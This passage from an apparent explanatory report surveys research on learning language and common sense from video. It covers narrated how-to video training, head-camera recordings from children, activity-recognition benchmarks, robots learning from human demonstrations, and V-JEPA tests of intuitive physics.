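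In training, half of the wrong sentences came from the same video as the clip. Otherwise a system could succeed by recognising the kitchen and ignoring what the cook's hands were doing. This made a large difference for cooking videos. Given a written description, the system had to find the right clip among about 3,500 from the cooking dataset YouCook2. The right clip was in its top ten 24.8% of the time, compared with 18.1% when all the wrong sentences came from other videos. The same model trained only on YouCook2's hand-written descriptions managed 21.5%.

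Miech and colleagues also tested whether the system could find the steps of a task in a video, such as the moment when someone adds oil to a car. It found 33.6% of them on average, against 31.6% for a system trained on steps that people had marked by hand. Training on a huge amount of loose narration therefore worked better than training on a small amount of careful annotation, at least for instructional videos. On clips from films, the system did worse than one trained on film descriptions, placing the right clip in its top ten results 14.0% of the time against 25.0%. Its scores rose as the team added training data and were still rising when they had used all of it.

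### Allowing for loose timing

Later in 2019, several of the same researchers changed the loss to deal with badly timed speech. Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, stopped insisting that a clip match the words spoken at that exact moment. They gave each clip several candidate sentences, its own and its nearest neighbours in time, and trained the networks to match at least one of them. The idea comes from multiple-instance learning, in which the learner knows that a group contains a correct example but not which one it is. In the notation used above, the loss becomes:

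loss = −log[Σ₊ exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

Σ₊ adds up over the candidate sentences, and Σ adds up over the candidates and all the wrong sentences together. (The researchers' own formula has no τ, but keeping it makes the numbers comparable.)

Suppose a clip shows a cook beating eggs while saying "my grandmother taught me this", and a few seconds later the cook says "whisk until it thickens". The clip has a similarity of 0.1 with the remark about the grandmother, 0.5 with the sentence about whisking, and 0.3 with a wrong sentence from another video. If only the words spoken during the clip count as its match, the probability of the match is 2.7 / 22.8, or about 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. Training would then pull clips of whisking towards sentences about grandmothers. If both of the cook's sentences count as possible matches, the probability is 151.1 / 171.2, or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.12.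 About 98% of the remaining pull is then towards the sentence about whisking.

This split depends on similarities that half-trained networks produce, so an early mistake could in principle reinforce itself. In practice the change helped when the number of candidate sentences was small. On the YouCook2 search, the right clip made the top ten 29.1% of the time with one candidate sentence and 35.0% with five. With 33 the figure fell to 28.3%, probably because sentences further away in time are more often irrelevant. With a different vision network and much larger training batches, which let the system go through the data more times, the figure reached 51.2%, about twice that of the first HowTo100M system. This time the vision network learned from raw pixels, without labelled pictures.

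The same experiments also show that such a system needs little language. Miech and colleagues used a simple text network that ignores word order, so "whisk the eggs before the sugar" and "whisk the sugar before the eggs" get identical embeddings. When they replaced it with a more sophisticated network that accounts for word order, the score on the cooking search fell from 35.0% to 26.7%. They concluded that spotting the main keywords is usually enough. So the method can teach a system what whisking looks like, but the system has to learn the grammar of a recipe some other way.

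### MERLOT and MERLOT Reserve

Matching clips to keywords also leaves out how events follow one another. In *MERLOT*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tried to teach this to a model of the same name. They trained it on 6 million YouTube videos, including how-to videos, home-life vlogs and local news. They cut each transcript into pieces of 32 tokens and paired each piece with a still frame from its middle, which gave 180 million pairs.

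MERLOT learned from three tasks at once. It matched frames to the transcript with a contrastive loss, using the whole transcript for context because the words in a single segment often don't describe what is going on. It also predicted hidden words, as BERT does, but with the frames as clues. Finally, it put shuffled frames back in order.

People ramble, so if the software hides words at random in the word-filling task, it often hides "umm" or "yeah", and it may hide the name of an object that the speaker repeats a moment later. The model can do well on such words without using the video frames. The team therefore made the software choose half of the hidden words from the 20% that the text side of the model weighted most heavily, which tended to be words for visible things.

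The researchers then trained MERLOT further on example questions from each of several tests. In Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a system sees a still from a film, answers a multiple-choice question about what is happening or why, and then picks the reason for its answer. MERLOT got both right 65.1% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the best earlier model of its size, which had learned from captioned pictures. It also set records on 12 tests about video. Without this further training, MERLOT could arrange the pictures of a five-part story to match the captions. It put 84.5% of pairs of pictures in the right order, compared with 78.7% for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match web images to their captions.

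Zellers and colleagues also removed parts of the training and measured the effect on the answer half of the film-still test. Removing the task of matching frames to transcript cut accuracy from 75.2% to 57.5%. Dropping the frame-ordering task made almost no difference. Training on HowTo100M gave 66.3%, and an equally large sample of the team's more varied videos gave 6.5 points more, which suggests that how-to videos cover too little of life. Training on captioned pictures gave 58.9%, although that collection was small and the model may have overfitted to it.

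MERLOT is only partial evidence for learning language from video, though, because the part of the network that combined words and pictures started with connection weights copied from a language model trained on a large amount of text.

Its successor, *MERLOT Reserve*, started from random connections and added sound. Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million videos and a billion frames. They divided each video into five-second segments and gave the model one frame from each, along with either the transcript or the sound. They hid a quarter of the text and sound snippets and trained the model, again with a contrastive loss, to pick the missing snippet out of a large pool of alternatives.

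In one example, the frames show popcorn cooking and the hidden snippet is the sound of the pops slowing down. By the end of training, the model gave the right snippet a probability of 60%, even when the alternatives included sounds from other stages of the popping. A transcript would not contain this information because nobody describes the pops aloud.

When the model had to predict one part of the sound from another, it could apparently match quirks of the microphone without learning anything about the scene. The team therefore trained it to predict sound only from frames and subtitles.

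MERLOT Reserve scored 72.0% on the film-still test, 6.9 points more than MERLOT. On questions about clips from television shows, it scored 86.1%, compared with 78.4% for MERLOT and 89.4% for humans. When naming the activity in a ten-second clip from 600 options, it scored 91.1%, compared with 89.6% for the best earlier system. Much of the improvement came from more data and a bigger network. In a controlled comparison, learning from sound added one percentage point on the film stills, and also learning from written web text added about one more.

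These scores also relied on further training with labelled questions. Without it, the best version got about 40% on a four-choice test about everyday situations in video, where guessing gives 25%. In 2022, that score beat systems trained on the test's own examples. Systems have improved a great deal since then.

### One child's view

The collections used for MERLOT are far larger than anything a child encounters. Children hear an estimated two to seven million words a year. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what a network could learn from a child's own experience, using recordings from a camera that one boy, Sam, wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months.

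The training data came from 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, and consisted of 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances that adults had addressed to him. The team first trained a vision network on the child's video alone, without labels. They then paired each utterance with a frame recorded at about the same time, and used the same contrastive loss to train a simple text network to agree with the vision network. The text network averages the embeddings of the words in an utterance. They called the model CVCL, for Child's View for Contrastive Learning.

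The test copied one that psychologists use with infants. The model received a word, such as "ball", and had to choose which of four pictures showed it. The 22 words in the main test named things or places from the boy's life, and the pictures were frames from his camera. CVCL chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then repeated the test with photographs of 64 objects on a white background, which looked quite unlike the boy's home.

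| Model | Frames from the child's camera (22 words) | Objects on a white background (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL with utterances and frames shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on hand-labelled pictures of the same kind as those in each test | 81.6% | 90.7% |

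The shuffled version was trained on the same frames and words as CVCL, but the words no longer matched the frames, and it did no better than guessing. So CVCL's knowledge came from the pairing of sight and speech. The researchers estimated that most of the words needed between ten and a hundred natural examples, and that one direct label was worth at least seven natural examples.

CVCL nearly matched CLIP on scenes from the boy's home but was far behind on the isolated objects, scoring above 50% on only 16 of the 64 words. Some of the other words were very rare in his recordings. "Kayak" and "pizza" had three examples each, compared with 481 for "ball". Still, the gap shows that what the model learned about objects was closely tied to one home.

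Some of the model's failures came from its training method. It confused "hand" with sand because adults mostly said "hand" when the boy was playing with sand. The contrastive loss could not correct this, since "hand" and "sand" both reliably went with pictures of sand. A child has more information because he can feel his hand, see an adult point to it, and hear "hand" while someone washes it, a moment the camera may have missed.

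The model could match one word to things that look different. "Stairs" matched two separate groups of pictures, one of indoor wooden stairs and the other of blue stairs outside. In principle, the single embedding for "whisk" could also match pictures of the tool and pictures of someone using it. The test did not cover this because it included no words for actions. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that training on separate still frames probably makes verbs harder to learn. Their model also received typed words, already separated, whereas a child hears continuous speech. The model could not act, but it benefited from what the boy chose to look at and pick up.

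The strongest published criticism is about whether the results apply to children. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that the training and resources of such networks differ too much from a child's for their success to show that children learn words without inborn knowledge of language. In particular, CVCL went through the same recordings up to 400 times in shuffled order, while a child experiences each day only once.

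Reliance on repetition matters less for human-level AI, because engineers can replay a video as often as they like and a machine doesn't have to learn as a child does. But it does affect how much data this route would need. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, tested this reliance by training the model on the boy's recordings once, in chronological order. The original method scored 27.5%, barely above guessing, compared with 57.3% when they trained it on repeated, shuffled recordings. Their own version, BabyCL, reached 43.4% in a single pass.

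BabyCL divides the recordings into events of about three minutes and also learns from the video between utterances. It stores past material to practise on again, so it doesn't learn from a single exposure either. Its visual memory could hold up to 60% of the whole stream, and it scored 38.5% with a memory a fifth of that size. People also replay their memories, but the remaining gap suggests that today's networks need much more repetition than a toddler does.

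### More children, and less alignment

The 2024 study used one child because only his recordings had human transcripts, and those covered only about a quarter of his videos. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) lists 221, 141 and 137 hours of video for the three children in the full collection. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) made the rest usable by transcribing about 500 hours with Whisper, a speech recognition model. They obtained 266,000 utterances, seven times as many as in the 2024 study.

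The machine transcripts contained errors, including invented repetitions that the researchers had to filter out. A model trained on them scored 56.9% on the original 22-word test, compared with 61.6% for one trained on human transcripts of the same videos. Excluding the videos that the test frames came from gave 57.1%, so the model had not simply memorised scenes. Training on all of the boy's recordings, about three and a half times the original data, raised the score only to 63.2%.

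On a harder test with 41 words, models trained separately on each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The researchers watched some of the recordings behind the lowest score and noticed that the child's parents often talked to each other about things out of view. More powerful text networks didn't help, which again suggests that the link between words and pictures was the bottleneck.

In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched what the child's camera saw, in recordings from 19 English-speaking families. They checked CLIP's scores against people's judgements. On average, only 12.6% of adults' utterances matched closely, with some families near 8% and others near 16%. "There's your green chair" would typically count as a close match, but a promise of cows on the next trip to Ohio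 would not. The true share may be somewhat higher, because people could match some utterances that CLIP scored poorly.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), from Meta and several universities, then compared four kinds of training material: 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 children, a similar amount of instructional video from HowTo100M, first-person video from adults, and captioned pictures. They scored how much better the words matched their own pictures than random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned pictures scored 0.92, instructional video 0.19, adults' first-person video 0.017 and the children's video 0.012. The figures depend on the model used for scoring, but with a stronger model, instructional video still scored about seven times as high as the children's video.

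Two common kinds of model trained on these collections took a new test of nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. Both did little better than chance after training on the head-camera video, but came close to CLIP after training on captioned pictures. The head-camera result is much worse than CVCL's 61.6%, but the tests differ. CVCL had to recognise 22 common things in the home where it had learned them, while the newer test covers rare words, whole sentences and cartoon pictures.

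These results favour training on narrated how-to video over video of ordinary life. Children learn well from speech that seldom matches what is in front of them, but models trained with current methods mostly can't. Better methods might close some of the gap. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a system that finds the separate objects in the boy's video, follows each one for a short time around an utterance, and uses a multiple-instance loss to match the words to any of them. The system scored 2.6 points higher than CVCL on a 15-word version of the test.

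### How current models take in video

Current commercial models usually learn language from text first and add vision afterwards. Lin and colleagues describe the standard method, which connects a trained vision network to a trained language model. The vision network turns still frames sampled from the video into embeddings. A small network called a projector then converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. Sound can be added in the same way, through its own encoder. The language model processes the images, sounds and words as one sequence and predicts the next piece of text.

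MERLOT Reserve already combined video frames, text and audio, but it could only choose among existing snippets, whereas newer models can write an answer. Designers also have to preserve the timing between sound and picture. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, released in 2025, places the frames and sound from each two-second stretch next to each other, so the model receives the words "hold it like this" along with the picture of the hand.

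Sampling frames can still miss movement. Google's 2025 developer guide for its Gemini models gives one frame per second as the default. A cook may whisk around the bowl several times in a second, so the model gets stills of a whisk in the eggs and has to infer the movement from the foam and the sound.

This order of training is almost the reverse of Harnad's proposal, in which a learner first connects a base set of words to the senses and then builds the rest from them. The language model has already processed "whisk" in many recipes and can explain how to use one before training on pictures links the word to what a whisk looks like. This link makes the system more useful, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model's command of language.

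AI companies say little about the video they train on. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists video among the training data, but doesn't give the amount or the share that has narration. The best-known account of OpenAI's use of YouTube, from *The New York Times*, concerned transcripts. The MERLOT paper, by contrast, gives the number of videos, how they were filtered and the share that came from local news (about 30%). Without such figures for commercial models, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's ability to name what is on screen comes from narrated video and how much from captioned photographs.

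## Recognising what people are doing and why

A system that matches "whisk" to clips of whisking can name something on the screen, but people watching a cook notice much more than names. "Understanding human activity" usually refers to at least four abilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

Suppose a video shows a man beating two eggs and melting butter in a pan. When the butter starts to brown, he lifts the pan off the heat for a few seconds, puts it back and pours in the eggs.

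- Naming an action means giving a short clip a label, such as "beating eggs" or "pouring".
- Following the steps means keeping track of their order and of what has changed. The butter went in before the eggs, and it was already brown when the man lifted the pan.
- Inferring the goal means recognising that he is making an omelette, and that he lifted the pan to keep the butter from burning.
- Saying what would have happened otherwise means knowing that the butter would have burned if he had left the pan where it was.

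One glance may be enough to name an action, but following its steps takes several moments. The person's goal is not visible, and a what-if question, such as whether the butter would have burnt, is about an event that no camera recorded. The video route depends most on inferring goals and answering what-if questions, because its last premise is that a system gains common sense by watching. For more than a decade, though, researchers mostly tested whether systems could name actions.

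### How the tests grew

The KTH dataset, which Schuldt, Laptev and Caputo released in 2004, shows 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving and clapping, mostly against plain backgrounds. Each video sequence is labelled with one of these six actions. The team's best method correctly labelled 71.7% of the 2,391 sequences, and other researchers had passed 90% by 2008.

UCF101 (2012), from the University of Central Florida, used real footage from YouTube. It has 13,320 clips in 101 categories, such as archery, applying lipstick and playing the cello, and its creators' own system labelled about 44% of them correctly. In 2017 DeepMind released Kinetics, which has 400 categories with at least 400 clips in each, every clip about ten seconds long and from a different YouTube video. Networks trained first on Kinetics and then on UCF101 got about 98% on UCF101, leaving little room for improvement.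 MERLOT Reserve was tested on naming activities with a version of Kinetics that has 600 categories.

In *A Survey of Video Datasets for Grounded Event Understanding*, Sanders and Van Durme (2024) reviewed 105 video datasets and found that most cover simpler events than the datasets used to study events in text. The video datasets with complex events tend to cover few kinds of event, and often use edited or staged material such as television shows.

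Ego4D (2022) moved away from short, edited clips. More than 900 people wore cameras while they cooked, gardened, worked and played, which produced 3,670 hours of first-person video. Unlike the narration in how-to videos, the accompanying text was written afterwards by annotators watching the footage. Ego4D has several tasks, such as finding where the wearer last saw an object, so it has no single overall score. EgoSchema (2023), built from Ego4D, has a single score based on 5,031 multiple-choice questions about the overall activity in a clip. In *EgoTools*, Tian, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a human score of about 76% on EgoSchema, and 70.3% for the best of the open models they list.

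### When one frame is enough

A system can get many of these labels right without following any action. A swimming pool suggests swimming even if nobody in it moves. Researchers showed this by withholding information from the system and measuring how much its score fell.

Networks can classify many videos without using movement, or with the person mostly hidden. In 2014, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues trained networks on a million YouTube videos of 487 sports. A network that looked at frames one at a time classified 59.3% of the videos correctly, and the best network that looked at several successive frames together classified 60.9% correctly. In 2016, He, Shirakabe, Satoh and Kataoka masked the part of each UCF101 frame where the person usually appears. Their network still classified about 47% of the clips correctly from the background, compared with about 57% from the whole picture.

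Shuffling a video's frames keeps every picture but destroys the order of events. In 2018, Zhou, Andonian, Oliva and Torralba found that shuffling hardly changed accuracy on UCF101. The same year, Xie and colleagues found that their network scored about 71% on Kinetics clips whether the clips ran forwards or backwards.

The company Twenty Billion Neurons released Something-Something in 2017 to try to block these shortcuts. Its makers paid people to film themselves acting out phrases such as "putting something into something" with whatever objects they had. The same mug can therefore appear under dozens of labels, and "opening something" may show a jar, a book or a drawer. Some labels differ only in how the action ends, such as picking something up and pretending to pick it up. The first version had 108,499 clips and 174 labels, and the makers' best system got only 11.5% right.

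The design largely worked as intended. When Xie and colleagues ran Something-Something clips backwards, accuracy fell from about 46% to 15%, since a reversed film of someone opening a jar shows someone closing it. By 2025 Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 had reached 77.3% accuracy on the dataset's second version, which has about 220,000 clips. This is good evidence that machines can now recognise movements and not only settings, but a system can name an action as "opening" or "closing" without knowing why anyone would want the jar open.

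### Steps, goals and what-ifs

Makers of newer tests apply Bisk and colleagues' standard for perception by giving a model the questions and answer options without the video. Some report the model's score, and others delete the questions it gets right.

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing all four abilities on the same footage. Annotators wrote questions about first-person clips of sports, cooking and bicycle repair, averaging 25 seconds. The team then removed any question that a text-only model answered correctly in two different wordings, a step that alone eliminated about 39% of the questions. On descriptive questions, which cover actions and their order, people scored 90.6% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 76.0%. On planning questions, about the reason for an action or the steps towards a goal, the scores were 84.0% and 68.8%. On counterfactual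 questions they were 76.6% and 49.5%. The gap was largest on questions about what would happen next, where the scores were 83.5% and 45.2%.

So the model did worst when the answer was not on the screen. The size of the gap is less certain. Models got credit only if they answered both wordings correctly, which lowered their scores by 10 to 12 points, while each person saw only one wording. Gemini also received only ten frames per clip and ran with its reasoning mode off. Only 89 of the questions were counterfactual. Foss and colleagues add that a strong model or a person can answer some of the questions from a single frame, because the last moment of a clip often shows what is coming.

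Models come closest to people at inferring goals. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) at Meta had 348 people act out everyday situations while wearing camera glasses. In one, the wearer has put something in a recycling bin and is looking at an item of a different kind, and the system must infer that the wearer wants to know whether that item can be recycled. On multiple-choice questions where the wrong options were similar to the right one, people scored 93% and the best model 84%. When the wrong options were unrelated, people scored 97% and the best model 91%.

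The models did much worse when they had to state the goal themselves instead of choosing from options. GPT-4.1, the best of them, scored 55%, with half credit for borderline answers. The goals in this test are also narrow, since each is a request that a phone or a pair of smart glasses could carry out. Similarly, in *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) found that models tested on Ego4D videos were close to people at inferring the camera wearer's goal, but worse at inferring the wearer's current belief and next action.

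Following steps over a long video is harder for AI models. *Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions about kitchen recordings lasting from 10 seconds to 75 minutes. One question is which object the cook touches third after fetching the oil and opening a drawer. People answered 91.8% of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40.1% correctly with 64 frames, 29.3% with one frame and 27.5% with no video. Guessing would give 20%.

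Sampling accounts for some of this failure. In a 75-minute video, 64 frames are more than a minute apart, so a system may never receive the frame it needs. Gemini's score rose to 49.8% with 1,024 frames. Showing the model where to look also helped. With 256 frames, circling and naming the relevant objects and choosing frames that contained them raised the score from 44.5% to 50.3%, which still left a gap of more than 40 points.

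Most of the errors came from the models misperceiving the video. Their written reasoning scored well for logic but poorly for perception, and it mentioned only 20% to 50% of the relevant objects. In one video, a mat moves while someone is vacuuming. GPT-5 plausibly but wrongly concluded that the vacuum cleaner had pulled the mat, when the person had picked it up.

Tian and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of tool use. Their questions, mostly set in kitchens, cover why someone chose a tool, what the tool did and what happened next. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.9% right, and people got 83.2%. On questions about visible facts, such as which tool touched which object, Gemini got only 51.7%, and people got 85.2%. It scored 70% to 75% on causes, procedures and spatial relations.

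A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 51.7% with 64 frames in order, 49.3% with the same frames shuffled, 46.9% with one frame and 42.7% with none. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the model achieved about three quarters of its improvement over guessing without any video. It had already learned a good deal in training about what people do with tools.

| Test | Questions | Guessing | People | Best model | Model without video |
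|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVQA (Foss and colleagues) | 793, each in two wordings | 20% | 84.8% | 61.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Makers removed questions a text-only model answered |
| WAGIBench (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 584 in the comparison with people | 25% | 93% | 84% | – |
| Minerva-Ego (Nagrani and colleagues) | 1,160 | 20% | 91.8% | 49.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27.5% |
| EgoTools-Bench (Tian and colleagues) | 1,000 | 12.5% | 83.2% | 66.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 42.7% (Qwen3-VL-8B) |

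*Video-MME-v2* (2026) has 3,200 eight-option questions on 800 general internet videos, including sport, cooking, art and lectures. Its makers removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone. People got 94.9% right and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, got 66.1%. The makers prefer a stricter score, which puts the questions in groups of four. In many groups, a model that gets two of the four right receives a quarter of the credit instead of half. On this score people got 90.7 and Gemini got 49.4, so the model often answered one question about a video correctly but missed a closely related one.

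When Gemini had only the pictures and no sound, its ordinary score fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. Reasoning at length before answering tended to help models more when they had subtitles, and it made some models worse when they had only pictures. These systems still seem to handle words more easily than pictures, even when the question is about a video.

Newer models have since replaced most of the models behind these scores. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoCaptioner*, tested some of the newer ones indirectly. Each model wrote a description of a first-person video, and Gemini 3.8 Flash then answered questions from the description alone. On EgoTempo, a test with 500 questions about short first-person videos, it answered 23.6% correctly from Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions and 52.6% from GPT-6 Astra's. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because this method penalises a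 model for details it noticed but left out of its description. They do suggest that the table understates what the best models can do by the end of 2026.

### Whether watching teaches acting

Bisk and colleagues' slogan about television and Roy's work with his robot both imply that watching is not enough. One way to test this is to train a robot on video of people and measure whether it gets better at its tasks. Most robots in these experiments run vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

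Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the company Physical Intelligence and reported it in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. People wearing head cameras, and sometimes wrist cameras, recorded three to five hours of each task. Software reconstructed the paths of their hands in three dimensions, and annotators described each step in words. The researchers then trained the model on the hand paths, treating the person as one more kind of robot. Each task included something that appeared only in the human video. For example, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, but only the human video covered sorting them by colour.

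When trained without video of people, the robot put eggs in cartons more or less at random and got 57% of them right. Adding the video raised this to 78%. The robot had learned from other robots' movements how to pick up eggs, and it learned from watching people how to sort them.

| Task | Robot data only | With human video | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% | Kareer and colleagues |
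| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% | Kareer and colleagues |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% | Kareer and colleagues |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% | Kareer and colleagues |

Smaller experiments suggest the same. In *ACE-Ego-0* (2026), a robot that learned to sweep cubes from 34 demonstrations succeeded in one trial out of ten. After the researchers added 419 recordings of people doing the task to its training, it succeeded in four. With so few trials the difference could be luck, but the recordings may have helped because the people's hands covered nearly five times as much of the workspace as the robot's demonstrations had.

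*HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises several earlier results. Training on human video raised the success rate of one system, EgoVLA, from 11% to 29% on long simulated tasks against unfamiliar backgrounds. Another, EgoMimic, scored 128 points with two hours of robot data and one hour of human data, against 74 with three hours of robot data. Human data is appealing largely because it is quick to collect. In an hour, a person can record about 1,400 demonstrations with their own hands, against 135 by steering a robot.

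Human video may even be better than robot recordings for initial training. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained models on equal amounts of either first-person human video or robot recordings, then trained both kinds further for the robot and tested them in simulation. With 500 hours of data or more, the models that started with human video succeeded more often. At 5,000 hours, they succeeded in unfamiliar scenes 52.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for those that started with robot recordings.

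Researchers disagree about how much robot data is still necessary. According to *HubEgo-100K*, the team behind the DexWild system found that too much human data relative to robot data made the robot worse. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports the opposite. With half an hour of data in total, the robot succeeded 65% of the time when all the data came from robots, 72.5% when a quarter came from people, and 95% when all of it did. This may be because HumanEgo converts the recordings into a form meant to be the same for a hand and a gripper, so the robot has less to unlearn. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) cites another system, EgoZero, that learned from smart-glasses recordings without any robot data and succeeded 70% of the time across seven tasks.

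These results count against a strict reading of the slogan about television, since some robots did learn to act from recordings of people acting. But most of the recordings contain far more than a television picture. The people in Kareer and colleagues' experiment kept their hands in view and repeated set tasks, and the training data included the measured position of each hand. A cooking video on YouTube has none of this. LAPA, another system that *HubEgo-100K* covers, is closer to ordinary watching because it infers the movements from the video itself. It outperformed a model trained on a large set of robot recordings.

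Kareer and colleagues saw a benefit from human video only when the model had already trained on robot data covering many places, tasks and types of robot. Even then, their software could not reliably tell how far a person's hand was open, so the model learned only from robot data when to close its gripper. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* explains that a robot cannot simply copy even a perfectly understood demonstration, because hands and grippers differ in shape, in how they can move and in how they touch things. In *World In Your Hands* (2025), human recordings generally improved success rates, but the rates for some tasks stayed low. The researchers concluded that they needed more precise recordings of people and better ways of transferring them to robot hands.

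## Predicting how everyday objects behave

In the story of the beer in the cooler, a reader works out that the beer is gone by assuming that things stay where people put them until something moves them, a rule the story never states. Psychologists use the term intuitive physics for such expectations, such as that objects persist when hidden, fall when nothing supports them and do not pass through each other.

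These expectations are a good test of whether a system gains common sense by watching, because almost any film of people and things illustrates them but people rarely put them into words. They are also easier to check than a cook's goals, since a film of a falling cup either obeys the laws of physics or doesn't.

### The baby experiments

Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at a scene. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a baby sees two scenes that match except that one contains an impossible event. In one scene, a ball rolls behind a screen, the screen drops and the ball is there. In the other, the ball has vanished. If babies look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to be there. Babies may also look longer for other reasons, such as a brighter colour, so experimenters usually show them ordinary versions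 first to get them used to the scene.

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used the method in 1985 to study what five-month-olds expect of hidden objects. Researchers have since reported similar expectations about support, gravity and solid objects, and have reported some of them in apes, crows and newly hatched chicks. Some psychologists conclude that people are born with a "core knowledge" of objects or develop it very early. If a learner needs that early knowledge, a machine that only watches video might never understand objects as well as people do.

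### Surprise as a number

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran the baby experiment on neural networks that predict video. The network receives a few frames and predicts what comes next, and software compares the prediction with the frames that follow. The size of the error is the network's "surprise", a term that implies no feeling. The software repeats this every two frames and averages the errors over the video.

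The test uses pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. The network passes a pair if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so random guessing would score 50%. Pairs are necessary because a busy street is harder to predict than an empty table, even when nothing impossible happens. To judge videos one at a time, Garrido and colleagues used the highest surprise at any moment, because a single impossible instant barely changes the average.

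Models that only write text don't produce a prediction error of this kind, so the researchers showed them both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics.

### Predicting pixels

The most direct way to learn from raw video is to predict every pixel of the missing part. This form of self-supervised learning has a problem when more than one future is possible.

Suppose a pencil stands on its tip and is equally likely to fall left or right. Only two pixels matter, one on each side, and each is 1 if the pencil covers it and 0 if not. Networks are often trained to minimise squared error. A network that predicts "left" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1² + 1² = 2 the other half, which averages 1. A network that predicts 0.5 for both pixels always has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The prediction with the lowest average error is therefore a faint pencil on both sides at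 once, which never happens, and with thousands of uncertain pixels the result is a blur.

Most current video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future at random. Diffusion models, the most common kind, start from random noise and remove it in steps, so each run produces one sharp video. But they still have to fill in details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *V-JEPA 2*, argue that a network should learn the path of a moving object and ignore the grass.

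### Predicting embeddings

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It hides part of a video and predicts the embedding of the hidden part rather than its pixels, so it can leave out details such as blades of grass. Meta's researchers built a video version, V-JEPA. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced it as a set of models trained on this task alone.

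The software divides a clip into small patches and removes some of them. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, write the loss as:

loss = (1/|M|) Σ ‖P(E(x), Δ)ᵢ − sg(Ē(y)ᵢ)‖₁

- y is the whole clip, and x is the same clip without the removed patches.
- M is the set of removed patches, |M| is how many there are, and Σ adds up over each removed patch i.
- E is the encoder, the network that turns patches into embeddings.
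- P is the predictor, a second network that estimates the embeddings of the removed patches. Δ tells it where they were.
- Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. It processes the whole clip and so supplies the right answers.
- ‖ ‖₁ means adding up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the right answer is (0.3, 0.5), the result is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.
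- sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the right answers as fixed and does not adjust Ē to reduce the loss.

If the encoder gave every patch the same embedding, the predictor could always output that embedding, and the loss would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Contrastive learning avoids it by using mismatched pairs, because a system that gives everything the same embedding can't distinguish the right sentence from the wrong ones. JEPA has no mismatched pairs, so it has to prevent collapse another way.

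V-JEPA relies instead on the stop-gradient and the slow copy. After each training step, the software updates the copy's connections like this:

new Ē = α × old Ē + (1 − α) × E

With α = 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current encoder at each step. The answers therefore barely change while the predictions move towards them, which keeps the two networks from quickly settling on one constant output. This works in practice but doesn't rule out that outcome, since a constant encoder would still have zero loss. Garrido and colleagues cut their training schedule short because the encoders would otherwise have partly collapsed near the end.

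Other researchers build the protection into the loss. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a robot-control model with an added constraint, which identical embeddings would violate, that pushes the embeddings to spread out evenly in all directions, like a round cloud of points.

JEPA doesn't remove uncertainty about the future. If an embedding records where a fallen pencil lies, the model still has to account for the pencil falling left or right. *VJEPA* (2026), which describes a different model from V-JEPA, points out that V-JEPA makes a single fixed prediction. The paper proposes predicting a range of possible embeddings with their probabilities instead. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far explored this only through theory and toy experiments.

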